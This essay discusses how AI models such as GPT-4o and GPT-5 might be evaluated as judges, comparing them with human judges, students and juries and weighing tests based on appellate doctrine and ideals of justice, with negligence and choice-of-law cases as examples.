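Court records seldom show which facts influenced a judge. To find out, researchers need to change one fact at a time, as Spamann and Klöhn (2016) did in an experiment with US federal judges, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. Each judge had 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case from an international tribunal. Each saw one of four versions of the case, which varied in whether a rather weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. The defendant's personal qualities were legally irrelevant.

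The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rate at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors who answered a survey had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools and found that the students responded to the precedent and not to the defendant.

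Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. It followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's qualities, much as the students had. They call it a formalist, meaning that it decided by the stated law alone, regardless of sympathy or whether the result was just. They tried and failed to make it decide more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that the chatbot Claude wrote and they edited, describes their prompts. One asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and another told it to consider sympathy. It would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

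The failure of the prediction prompt is a particular problem for a machine that is supposed to pass the judge test. A formalist could still predict other judges' decisions well if it knew that they were not formalists, just as an honest lawyer can predict that a witness will lie. GPT-4o apparently lacked this information about judges or couldn't use it.

Later models have shown a similar tendency, with exceptions. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges. Across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions, people balanced the law against justice. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, while models told to decide justly disregarded the legal rules. Asking the models to predict judges' decisions, or to consider sympathy, made them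 somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people. Posner has reported that models made no mistakes in applying the rules about which state's law governs a case, while human judges were inconsistent.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models can be biased towards sympathetic people. It tested five models, two of them versions of ChatGPT 5, for the virtuous victim effect, people's tendency to credit victims of wrongdoing with better characters than other people who behave the same way. The effect was stronger in the models than in people. The models were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one attractive quality improves people's opinion of somebody's other qualities. GPT-4o's formalism in one war crimes appeal is therefore a poor guide to how a newer model would treat, say, an injured shopper.

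### Whether it is a defect to judge like a student

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals, "unless we think that students are better judges than professionals". The passage is quoted by Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor who discussed the study in 2025. GPT-4o decided as the students did, and most people would agree that experienced judges are better than students, so GPT-4o must be worse than the judges.

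The first premise is about judging in general, but the experiment compared responses to only two features of a single case. Experienced drivers are safer than learners overall, but learners may be better at checking their mirrors, and checking them as often as a learner does wouldn't be a fault in a self-driving car. To show that GPT-4o was worse than the judges, Posner and Saran would need a reason to think the judges were right about precedent or sympathy.

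The better argument for the judges concerns precedent. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent in their experiment as weak, and lawyers presumably learn with experience how much weight a weak precedent deserves. If the judges gave it little weight for that reason, the students and GPT-4o were too deferential. However, the experiment can't show whether the judges considered the precedent and judged it weak or paid it little attention.

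The case for the judges' sympathy is weaker. Posner and Saran argue that human judges' ability to depart from rules that would lead to bad results is a strength. But a judge who thought the law too harsh on people in the defendant's position would have a reason to depart from it for both defendants. The judges in the experiment treated the two differently because of personal qualities that had no bearing on the legal issue. Mercy towards a particular person has a recognised place in sentencing, but it's harder to see why it should affect a ruling on whether a lower court got the law right. Spamann and Klöhn themselves equate sympathy with bias when they compare judges and students.

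It is also unclear how strongly judges respond to sympathy in general. The war crimes experiment had 31 judges and four versions of the case, so only about eight judges saw each version. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reports a larger experiment, in which 61 federal judges decided a car accident case. It found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions and at best weak evidence that the law did. A machine that ignored sympathy could therefore closely resemble a judge in the accident case but not in the war crimes case.

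Posner reasons differently about law exams. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, he says "there isn't an objective grade" and that most exams probably have a range of reasonable grades. He doesn't assume that a machine is wrong when it disagrees with a professor. Close cases may also have a range of reasonable decisions, and the tester then has to choose which judge to use as the standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* deals with this by comparing the sentences models impose with the average from 123 retired judges, which is at least less arbitrary than relying on whichever judge happened to hear the case.

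Posner and Saran summarize their evidence more cautiously, and more fairly, in the introduction to their study. They say that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did, and that whether this made it a better or worse judge may depend on questions that legal philosophers have failed to settle for centuries. The inference from the students works only if judges' decisions are the measure of good judging, so it can't be an argument for the judge test.

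### The official story

Posner offered an explanation for the models' formalism in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he argued that models learn the "official story" of law, meaning the formal reasoning in published opinions, but not what actually influences judges' decisions, because judges don't write that down.

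The war crimes experiment supports him on this point. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but not the defendant's qualities. Anyone who read only those opinions would have concluded that precedent decided the case. A model that learned from thousands of similar opinions would presumably make the same mistake about judges. That would explain why GPT-4o ruled like a formalist even when Posner and Saran asked it to predict a panel.

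Training a machine on outcomes as well as opinions might partly fix this. If judges ruled more often for sympathetic defendants, a program that saw enough cases could learn the pattern even if no judge admitted to it, but only if the record described what made those defendants sympathetic. The file always includes a party's name but often omits his manner in the witness box, and a judge who writes up the facts after deciding may leave out whatever does not fit the ruling.

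Posner's point also weakens a main reason for preferring judges to juries, that judges explain themselves. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that society mostly accepts judges' opinions as legitimate because of the principled work they represent, and that text from a language model has no comparable work behind it. Posner also says that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Yet the judges in the war crimes experiment left out of their opinions the factor that best predicted their decisions. They may have been unaware of it, or known that the law did not allow it.

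Judge Norton was asked what she does when the law compels a result that would set a bad precedent. She said she would "hold my nose and do it". She might use a footnote to say she disliked the result, or urge the higher court to think again. Her answer is an official account, so it can't show how she or other judges behave in an experiment. But it shows which behaviour she would defend in public, and that behaviour is closer to GPT-4o's than to that of the 31 judges.

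If judges uphold one defendant's conviction and overturn another's because the second defendant is more likeable, a test based on matching their rulings would reward a machine for doing the same. A tester who takes the judges' stated reasons seriously would mark the machine down, and would have to score it against the law those reasons cite.

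## The case for testing machines against appellate doctrine

Higher courts check judges' decisions against the same law that the judges cite in their opinions. If the store loses the grocery case and appeals, the appellate court checks the decision against the law of negligence, not against how a hundred juries would have voted or what most trial judges would have done. A tester who marks a machine against appellate doctrine therefore uses the measure that courts already apply to trial decisions.

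Doctrine is also a convenient answer key. Courts publish it, so the store, the shopper and the tester can all read beforehand that a shopper must show notice. It binds both sides alike, since she must show notice whatever her name is. A tester can check the machine's account of the law against the published opinions without having to find out how anyone felt about her.

Another argument for testing against doctrine is that the public can influence it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that private companies currently write most of the principles that AI systems follow, often with little public scrutiny. Law in a democracy ideally comes from open procedures that the public can hold to account. People who dislike a doctrine can challenge it in court or ask a legislature to change it, which they cannot do with a company's internal policy.

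### Sixty-one judges and a car accident

The best evidence that machines can meet this test comes from Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026). After GPT-4o followed precedent in the war crimes appeal, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges.

The case raises a problem that lawyers call choice of law. When an accident has links to several states, the court has to decide which state's law governs it. Klerman and Spamann placed the lawsuit in Wyoming or South Dakota, and the accident in Kansas or Nebraska, with both parties living in the other of those two states. Wyoming courts apply a traditional rule, under which the law of the place of the accident governs. South Dakota courts apply a standard, under which the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the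 dispute governs. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived. So the correct answer depends on where the court sits:

| Court | Accident in Kansas, parties live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

They also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party, which made eight versions. Each judge had 50 minutes to decide one of them.

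The Ukrainian legal news site sud.ua reports in *GPT-5 здобув перемогу над суддями-людьми у юридичному протистоянні* that GPT-5 chose the correct law every time, while the judges did so in 52 per cent of cases. A French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, breaks the results down. GPT-5 did better than the judges under both the rule and the standard, by margins too large to attribute to chance. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but that difference could be chance. In two of the eight versions, both set in Wyoming, every judge chose correctly, though only seven or eight judges saw each version. Sympathy had no detectable effect on either GPT-5 or the judges.

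All but one of the other models did less well. According to sud.ua, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 100 per cent, its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro 92, OpenAI's o4-mini 79 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50.

A score near 50 per cent could come from guessing or from a consistent preference. Someone who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in both Wyoming cells of the table and wrong in both South Dakota cells. Someone who always preferred Nebraska law would also be right in two of the four cells. Klerman and Spamann reported something like the first pattern in *Law Matters*, a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a blog. Judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead. They also reported some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. In a 2021 draft,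 Klerman and Spamann wrote that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. So the judges' errors probably reflect a preference for the older rule and a reluctance to cut an injured person's compensation, as well as any carelessness.

These preferences also make it hard to learn from the experiment whether rules constrain judges more than standards do. The rule always pointed to the place of the accident and the standard always pointed to the parties' home state. If judges simply favour the place of the accident, they will seem to obey the rule better than the standard. The published version found at best weak evidence that rules constrain judges more, though the 2021 draft had claimed stronger evidence.

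### What counts as an error

Both studies count as an error any departure from the law as the researchers understood it. Posner and Saran kept Klerman and Spamann's definition so that they could compare the results, but they concede that a departure need not be lawless. A judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives her to reach an answer that a surface reading would not suggest. A South Dakota judge who thought the place of the accident mattered most was arguably weighing the relationships between the states and the dispute, as the standard requires. Posner and Saran do not claim that GPT-5's perfect score makes it the better judge, and they end by asking whether models are becoming better or worse than human judges.

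The concession covers only some of the judges' errors. Judges also departed from the Wyoming rule, which gave them no comparable discretion. American appellate courts generally decide which state's law applies without deferring to the trial judge, so a South Dakota judge might have weighed the relationships sensibly and still been reversed on appeal. Under the appellate test, each version of the case therefore has one right answer, assuming that Klerman and Spamann read South Dakota law as the state's higher courts would.

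That makes choice of law an unusually favourable subject for the test, and GPT-5's score has other limits. It comes from eight versions of a single legal problem. Klerman and Spamann's draft explaining the experiment had been available since 2021, so GPT-5 may have been trained on it. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing a question's format can change a model's interpretation of a legal text. A more convincing test would use unpublished problems and several wordings of each.

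Posner and Saran have suggested that models might do well here regardless of memory, partly because they appear to have safeguards from their developers that favour following the law, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*. The formalism that counted against GPT-4o on the judge test would be an advantage on this test.

### What a higher court will leave standing

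Appellate courts defer to the trial court on whether someone took reasonable care instead of deciding the question themselves. How they defer depends on whether a jury or a judge made the decision.

An appellate court reviews a jury's verdict for sufficiency of the evidence. It reads the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that won, assumes that the jurors resolved conflicts in the testimony in that side's favour, and asks whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict. If a judge sat alone, an American federal court reviews her findings of fact for clear error and overturns one only if it has a "definite and firm conviction" that she made a mistake. The Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) that when the evidence permits two views, a judge's choice between them cannot be clear error. Federal courts usually review a judge's finding of negligence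 in the same way.

In the grocery case, the spill had been on the floor for 25 minutes and the store inspected once an hour. If the jury finds for the shopper, the appellate court assumes the jurors thought 25 minutes was long enough for a careful store to find the spill, and it affirms because reasonable people could think so. If the jury finds for the store, the court also affirms, because the shopper had to prove her case and reasonable jurors could think an hourly check was adequate for a quiet shop. A judge sitting alone could also have decided either way.

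Other facts would allow only one verdict. If a customer dropped a bottle ten seconds before the fall and no employee was nearby, an appellate court would overturn a verdict that the store should have found the spill. It would also overturn a finding that the store had no notice if the manager had watched the spill for an hour and done nothing. Between these extremes, courts have to decide case by case which facts permit either verdict.

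A tester can therefore fail a machine for going outside the range but cannot rank machines that stay within it. In a benchmark of 100 spill cases, 20 might allow only one verdict and 80 might allow either. Suppose three machines get the 20 right, but in the other 80 one always finds for the shopper, another always finds for the store, and the third tosses a coin. All three would score 100 per cent, although lawyers would see them as different judges. A fourth machine that weighed the facts of the 80 open cases carefully but missed one of the 20 would come last with 99 per cent.

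A defender of the test can accept this result. If the law permits either verdict in 80 cases, a tester who prefers one of the machines must be measuring something besides law. Legal philosophers separately dispute whether one of two permissible verdicts can still be mistaken about the standard. But under this defence, the test cannot evaluate the verdicts in most of the benchmark's cases, which are the ones where the parties most need a decision-maker's judgment. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said that in close calls he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

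Dropping the 80 open cases would make the scores easier to interpret. But the benchmark would then test whether a machine can recognise clear cases, and a high score would be weak evidence of how it judges reasonable care when reasonable people differ.

### How the range can change

The range also moves when a court turns part of a standard into a rule, as happened in the railway-crossing case, *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). Nathan Goodman was driving a truck towards a crossing where a building blocked his view of the line. He slowed to five or six miles an hour, and a train travelling at 60 or more killed him. His widow sued, the jury found for her, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict. The Supreme Court reversed. Holmes's opinion held that a driver in Goodman's position had to stop and get out to look, though Holmes had earlier praised juries in negligence cases.

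Seven years later, the Court heard *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934). John Pokora, also driving a truck, came to a crossing with four tracks, where parked boxcars hid the line to the north. He stopped, looked, listened and heard nothing, but a passenger train hit him as he drove on. The trial judge ruled for the railway without letting the jury decide, and the appeals court agreed, relying on *Goodman*. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the Supreme Court, sent the case back for a jury. He wrote that drivers hardly ever get out to look, that doing so is often useless because a train can arrive while the driver walks back and starts the truck, and that it can even be dangerous because the driver may be standing on the tracks. Cardozo limited *Goodman* and warned courts to be cautious about turning standards of behaviour into rules of law.

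In 1930, a tester scoring machines on Pokora's accident would have passed one that ruled against him because he had stayed in his truck and failed one that left the question to a jury. By the end of 1934, the second machine would have been right. An appellate answer key therefore needs a date, and a machine can get a case wrong just because it relies on an opinion that a later court has narrowed.

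The episode also shows a weakness in fidelity to doctrine as a goal. Between 1927 and 1934, a machine that followed *Goodman* perfectly would have blamed drivers for omitting a precaution that Cardozo thought useless or even dangerous. The usual answer is that *Goodman* would have bound a trial judge too, and that correcting it was the Supreme Court's job. That is a good answer for a machine in a trial judge's position, but it offers less help in judging a machine that advises the Supreme Court, which had to decide whether its own doctrine was sound.

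Sometimes higher courts have not settled a question of law. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared formal versions of ten legal provisions, produced by eight models, by looking for cases in which they gave different results. One provision was the European Union's ban on certain systems that sort people by biometric data, such as their faces, which has an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models read the exception as covering any categorization of biometric data for law enforcement. The other four also required the data to have been lawfully acquired, so the models split evenly over a system marketed to national police forces. Human commentators disagree too. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while civil-society groups argue for a narrower reading. Until a court with authority over the question rules,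 a tester who marks either group of models wrong is relying on a prediction of that ruling or on a favourite commentator.

### Scoring the support for each claim

Because outcomes often cannot separate good machines from bad ones, some researchers want to score how well the law supports a machine's answer. The most detailed proposal comes from Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), who argue in *Position* that testers should check each important legal claim for "legal warrant."

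They define warrant as a relation *W*(*c*, *a*, *k*) between a claim *c*, a legal authority *a*, and a context *k* that includes the place, the date and the stage of the proceedings. The claim has warrant if five conditions hold:

1. The source exists.
2. It supports the claim.
3. It applies in that context.
4. It is current on that date.
5. It has the status that the machine gives it, so that, for example, the machine does not present a dissenting opinion as binding law.

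The main example is a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A machine answers yes and cites a real federal rule that sets a 30-day deadline for civil appeals. But the next paragraph of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A tester who checks only whether the citation is real and relevant would pass the answer, but it fails on warrant because the 30-day provision does not apply to this person.

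The same check works on legal statements about the grocery spill. If a machine writes that a California shopper must show notice and cites *Ortega*, the case directly supports the claim. If it writes that hourly inspections are always too infrequent and cites the same case, the citation is real and relevant, but the court set no such limit. Citing *Ortega* to decide a spill in Georgia would apply the wrong state's law, and citing *Goodman* today for a duty to get out and look would rely on a rule that the Court limited in 1934.

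Taranukhin and Shwartz also score what the machine does when support is weak. It may answer, narrow its answer, ask for missing facts, warn, correct a false assumption or decline, and the right response can combine several of these. A machine that refuses every question makes no unsupported claims, but it loses credit for withholding help the law would support. If it states an unsupported deadline as settled law in a high-risk case, it gets no credit for the response. An argument that would lose in court can still have warrant if the machine presents it as an argument and discloses the authority against it.

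Their labels for support range from direct support to contradiction, and include "unsettled" for questions on which authorities conflict or no controlling authority exists. None quite fits the conclusion that the store was negligent, because settled California law leaves that question to the jury. A tester could still use warrant to separate a machine that presents its verdict as compelled by law from one that states that a jury could go either way. That would improve on scoring the verdict alone, but two machines that accurately described the range of possible verdicts and then chose opposite sides would still get the same score.

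The evidence for the proposal is thin so far. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six adversarial prompts, wrote three answers to each by hand, and labelled 42 pairs of claims and authorities. They did this to show that the labels were usable, and they tested no actual model. Marking real answers at scale would take lawyers many hours, and a language model is a risky substitute. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), GPT-5 accepted some citations with deliberately corrupted page numbers. For a Supreme Court case cited to page 457 instead of page 462, it wrote that the cited material contained the exact language in question. Taranukhin and Shwartz themselves want experts to confirm a model's labels for high-risk claims.

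Even a reliable check that legal authority supports a machine's verdict doesn't show how the machine reached it. When doctrine permits either verdict, the machine can choose one first and then find sound authority for it.

### Scoring the method of interpretation

A tester could instead ask whether the machine reasons by a method that lawyers accept. Kolt and colleagues survey ways of adapting legal interpretation to guide AI systems when existing rules do not settle what to do. Their survey covers the design of AI systems in general, not the marking of verdicts, but a tester could build a scoring scheme from the methods they describe.

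One method is analogy with earlier cases. For the grocery spill, a machine would compare the store's hourly inspections with the inspection gaps in the California decisions about the spool of thread, the banana and the syrup, and explain which differences mattered. Another method relies on the text and on conventions of interpretation, some of which limit the sources a decision-maker may consult. A tester could mark down any consideration from outside those sources, such as the shopper's name, if the machine mentioned it.

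These methods can lead to different answers. On the biometric exception, a machine that relies on the wording might reach the civil-society groups' reading, while one that relies on the lawmakers' purpose might reach the Commission's, or the other way round. Kolt and colleagues list the interpretive method among the decisions that designers must make, and they deliberately avoid choosing between rival theories of law. A tester must either choose one method or accept any recognised method, which would again allow several answers to get full marks.

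They also describe a method that interprets law in light of general moral principles such as justice and fairness. They think AI systems cannot yet do this effectively, though future ones might. To score a machine on it, a tester would need to know what fairness requires between this shopper and this store, and no appellate opinion settles that.

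## The case for testing machines against an ideal of justice

A tester who scores machines against justice has to argue for every reference answer, but the effort is worthwhile because a machine can score well on the other tests by repeating human mistakes. It passes the jury test by copying the juries' harsher treatment of the second shopper. In 1930 it could have passed the appellate test by blaming a driver for not taking a precaution that the Supreme Court later called useless.

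The argument for the justice test starts from lawmakers' use of moral words such as "reasonable", "good faith" and "fair dealing". If the law requires reasonable care for the shopper, she is entitled to care that really was reasonable, and a jury's dislike of her name doesn't change how much care that is. The legal scholar Glanville Williams (1961), in *The Law of Negligence*, complained that talk of what a reasonable man does sounds like a statement of fact, when "in truth the question is how people ought to behave". Ordinary usage gives his view some support. Baumgartner and Kneer used machine-learning models to classify laypeople's uses of "reasonable", and the models labelled most of them evaluative. That doesn't show which values people have in mind, or that their evaluations can be correct.

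The argument is stronger when one machine decides many cases. Holmes's tolerance for jurors' prejudice is easier to share when each jury decides only one. If insurers across a country used the same machine to value injury claims, and it had learned to undervalue claims from people with foreign names, all of those claimants would get lower offers. The next machine would then learn from records of those settlements. Whether models do have human prejudices is a separate question, but a test that rewards them for it gives developers no reason to remove it.

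### The tugs without radios

The best-known legal authority for holding people to more than common practice is *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), a case about two tugboats. In Hand's account, the tugs left Norfolk, Virginia, in March 1928, each towing three barges of coal, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed an evening forecast of worsening winds and would have sought shelter if they had heard it. The masters of four other tows had already taken shelter that afternoon.

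The owners could argue that almost no one else in the trade supplied radios. According to the edited opinion in Whitney's *Case brief*, only one company supplied its tugs with them, and the sets aboard these two tugs belonged to the crew and were "partly a toy". Hand still held the tugs liable. He wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

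A machine that had learned the standard of reasonable care from what tug owners did in 1928 would have excused both tugs. A tester who used the owners' practice as the answer key would have given it full marks.

The decision is a little weaker authority than the famous sentence suggests. Hand added that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and others didn't, so he could decide the case without overruling a settled practice. He also wrote that courts must in the end say what care requires. The opinion therefore supports the idea that a community can be wrong about care, but under it, judges are the ones who correct the community.

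### Dworkin and hard cases

Patel and colleagues thought that reasonableness typically has no ground truth. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, writing from the 1970s onwards, defended nearly the opposite view about hard cases, those that settled law does not clearly decide. He argued that even in these cases one side almost always has a right to win, and that the judge's job is to discover which.

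Dworkin argued partly from fairness to the loser. If the law had no answer about hourly inspections, a judge who ruled against the store would be inventing a duty after the accident and making the store pay for breaking it. He also pointed out that when judges argue about a hard case, they treat it as a question they might get wrong, which would make little sense if any answer were as good as another.

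To explain what a right answer would be, he imagined a judge called Hercules, who has unlimited time and ability. Hercules looks for the principles that fit the existing statutes and decisions well enough and give them the best moral justification, then decides the new case by those principles. In the grocery case, Hercules could not drop the requirement that the shopper show notice, because too many decisions depend on it. He might conclude that those decisions rest on a principle that a business inviting the public in must look for dangers it can easily find, and then ask whether an hourly check satisfied that principle.

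Dworkin's right answer has to continue existing law, not simply be the fairest outcome, so it falls somewhere between the appellate test and the justice test. He didn't think anyone could prove which answer was right, and he expected competent lawyers to keep disagreeing. A tester who accepts his thesis has reason to think most cases have a right answer, but still has no answer key.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that the law does not settle some cases, leaving judges to use their discretion. If he was right, the justice test could still work, since a judge can use discretion well or badly, but it would then measure something other than knowledge of the law.

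### Miller and Perry's proof

Even if hard cases have right answers, those answers might depend on what the community does or believes. Miller and Perry (2012), in *The Reasonable Person*, try to rule this out. They divide definitions of the reasonable person into positive ones, based on what people do or believe, and normative ones, based on an ethical commitment such as maximizing welfare or equal freedom. They argue that only normative definitions are logically acceptable.

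Common practice has the problem Hand identified, and it also provides no cut-off for carelessness. Suppose a survey found that 30 per cent of stores checked their floors every 15 minutes, 50 per cent every half-hour and 20 per cent every hour. Somebody would still have to decide whether the hourly stores were careless or just less careful than most. Miller and Perry's *Good Faith Performance*, which extends the approach to contracts, treats common practice and common moral views as two forms of community standard. It concludes that every way of defining such standards is either theoretically unsound or impractical.

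Their main tool is social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how to combine many people's judgments into one. The economist Ariel Rubinstein had already asked whether anyone could derive the reasonable man from the views of actual people. Miller reports in *The "Reasonable Man" and other legal standards* that Rubinstein found no method could meet several attractive conditions unless one person's views always prevailed. Miller then built a different model. He explains it most fully in *Community Standards* (Miller, 2013), a paper on obscenity, where he notes that he and Perry had used the model for negligence.

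Applied to negligence, the model works like this. Each member of the community sorts every possible way of acting into reasonable and negligent. Nobody may condemn all of them, because then no one could comply, and the community's standard may not condemn all of them either. The method of combining people's views has to meet four conditions:

1. If everyone has the same standard, that is the community's standard (homogeneity).
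2. If everyone becomes more tolerant, the community's standard does not become stricter (responsiveness).
3. Nobody's view counts for more than anybody else's (anonymity).
4. The method does not favour any way of acting in advance (neutrality).

Majority voting, the obvious candidate, can fail before these conditions come into play. Suppose a town has three residents. Ana thinks a store is careful only if staff patrol the aisles, Ben only if it lays non-slip mats, and Carla only if someone watches the floor on camera. All three think a warning sign is inadequate. Two of the three reject each of the other measures, so a majority condemns the store whichever one of the four it chooses.

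Under the four conditions, the community must instead accept patrols, mats and cameras. If the residents had all rejected only the sign, homogeneity would have excluded it. They now reject more methods than that, so responsiveness keeps the sign excluded. The community has to accept something, so it must accept at least one of the other three methods. Each has exactly one supporter, and anonymity and neutrality rule out breaking the tie by who the supporter is or which method it is, so all three must be accepted. If the residents later come to accept more methods, responsiveness requires the community to keep accepting these three.

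Conduct is therefore negligent only if everyone condemns it. The general result requires each person to accept at least as many ways of acting as there are people in the community, which is a mild condition if the possible ways of acting are almost endless. For a jury, the rule amounts to requiring unanimity, as some courts do. The rule is unworkable for a town of 20,000 adults, because a single resident who saw nothing wrong with hourly checks would clear the store. Miller concludes in *The Problem of Obscenity* that community standards "do not and cannot exist".

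The proof is valid, but neutrality is a doubtful condition for the grocery case. Miller defends it for obscenity because nobody has found an objective way to compare one work with another. Inspections are easy to compare, since checking every 15 minutes is more careful than checking every hour. If each resident names the longest acceptable gap, the community can adopt the middle answer, and a majority will never condemn every schedule. Many of the quantities in Patel and colleagues' survey have a scale like this. The proof is a bigger problem when a jury must judge a store's patrols, mats, lighting and staffing together, because people may rank the combinations differently.

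It also does not affect some versions of the jury test. Patel and colleagues compared spreads of answers, so they did not have to combine people's views into one standard. Tobia (2018) and Jaeger, among others, would use common practice as only one part of reasonableness.

Arbel is suspicious of purely normative definitions for another reason. He asks how far they are principled and how far they are a way of "coping with our lack of tools" for finding out what people think. This lack of tools may explain why such definitions appeal to some scholars. But the difficulty Miller and Perry raise would remain even if a court knew every resident's considered opinion, so cheaper surveys or simulated jurors would not remove it.

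Miller and Perry deliberately endorse no particular normative definition, so a tester who accepts their argument still has to choose an ideal. They admit that all such definitions raise practical problems, but they think these can be partly overcome.

### Efficient precaution and equal respect

One ideal defines reasonable care as efficient precaution, the level that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Hand's formula rests on this idea. *The Many Faces of Negligence* considers an injurer negligent if a little more precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The ideal has roots in legal practice as well as economics. *Origin of the Modern Standard of Due Care in Negligence* observes that leading commentators, many courts and some standard jury instructions describe due care in terms of utility, which may mean economic efficiency.

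To apply it to the spill, suppose the store is open 12 hours a day, 360 days a year, and each check takes five minutes of an employee's time at $20 an hour. Suppose also that there is one fall every two years with hourly checks, that there would be one every four years with half-hourly checks, and that a fall costs $20,000 on average. All these figures are invented.

| Yearly figures | Hourly checks | Half-hourly checks |
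|---|---|---|
| Cost of checks | $7,200 | $14,400 |
| Expected falls | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Expected cost of falls | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $17,200 | $19,400 |

Checking twice as often would cost another $7,200 but save only $5,000. By this ideal, the store that checked hourly took reasonable care, so the correct verdict is "not negligent".

The rival ideal is equal respect for the interests of both parties. Jaeger quotes the legal scholar Gregory Keating, who observes that the economic account sets care at the level one rational person would choose if she bore both the costs and the benefits of the risk. But here they fall on different parties, since the store keeps the $7,200 and the shopper tears the ligaments in her knee. Someone who takes equal respect as the ideal compares what each of them bears, and does not let a modest saving for one outweigh a serious injury to the other just because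 it comes out ahead in total.

If the store has 200,000 customer visits a year, the extra checks cost less than four cents a visit. That is a small burden compared with months of difficulty walking, so the store should have checked every half-hour. If the checks were timed independently of the spill, half-hourly checks would have had about a five-in-six chance of finding the milk within 25 minutes. The correct verdict is then "negligent".

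Each ideal has a weakness. The efficient answer depends on the price the tester puts on a fall, and here half-hourly checks are worth their cost only above $28,800. At $47,200, the amount Ortega's jury awarded, the store would be in the wrong under both ideals. If the price includes lost wages, a store with poorer customers could check its floors less often, which a believer in equal respect would reject. Equal respect has no formula, though, and it is hard to say how much it requires. Checks every five minutes would prevent still more falls, but at some point the expense becomes a serious burden too.

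The shopper's name makes no difference under either ideal, because it changes neither the cost of the checks nor the harm of a fall. A tester therefore does not need to decide what the store owed the two shoppers before marking a machine down for treating them differently.

### Whose ideal, and who marks it

People can disagree about justice even when they agree on every fact, as in the spill case. Dworkin replied that disagreement doesn't show that nobody is right. That is a fair philosophical point, but a tester needs reference answers that other people will accept. A more practical reply is to score only the cases on which the main ideals agree. Hand noted that a reliable radio cost a tug owner little and gave great protection, so the owners of the two tugs were wrong under both ideals. So is a store manager who watches a spill for an hour and does nothing. As with the appellate test,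 though, testers would learn little about the close cases.

An ideal chosen by a developer also has no public authority. Williams thought the reasonable man was a phantom reflecting an ideal held by the judge or jury, so human decision-makers put their own morality into the standard too. But the public, through constitutions and statutes, has given that job to judges and juries, not to software companies. A tester can answer that marking a machine wrong takes nothing away from the store. That is true while the test only informs people about machines, but not when a court or an insurer picks its machine by the score, because the developer's ideal then affects people who never agreed to it. Requiring developers to publish the ideal, or letting a public body choose it, would partly meet the objection.

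The remaining objection is that scoring a machine against an ideal requires someone's judgment. The other tests also require it to some degree, because somebody has to decide whose answers count and how to combine them, and Miller himself regards defining a community standard as inherently normative. Still, a count of verdicts is easier to check than an argument about what stores owe their customers.

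*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) tries to avoid the problem for criminal sentences. It treats the correct sentence as unknown and uses the judges' average as a conservative benchmark. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did, and the study infers that such models are closer to any plausible true answer. The inference works if the judges' errors are scattered evenly around the right sentence, but fails if they share a bias. Suppose the just sentence for an offence is two years and judges give between three and five, averaging four. A model that always gives four years matches the average, but a judge who gives three is closer to the just sentence.

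### Models told to follow the law or to do justice

Even if people agreed on an ideal of justice, a machine might be unable to weigh justice against the law. Katz and Zamir's experiments with short written cases suggest this. People balanced the two, while the models mostly gave weight to whichever one the instructions named. Models told to follow the law largely left justice out of both their reasoning and their decisions.

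Suppose a tenant misses the rent deadline because she is in hospital, and her lease lets the landlord evict her for paying one day late. A model that behaved as these did would tend to rule for eviction under the first instruction and disregard the lease under the second. A person might enforce the lease but give her time to pay.

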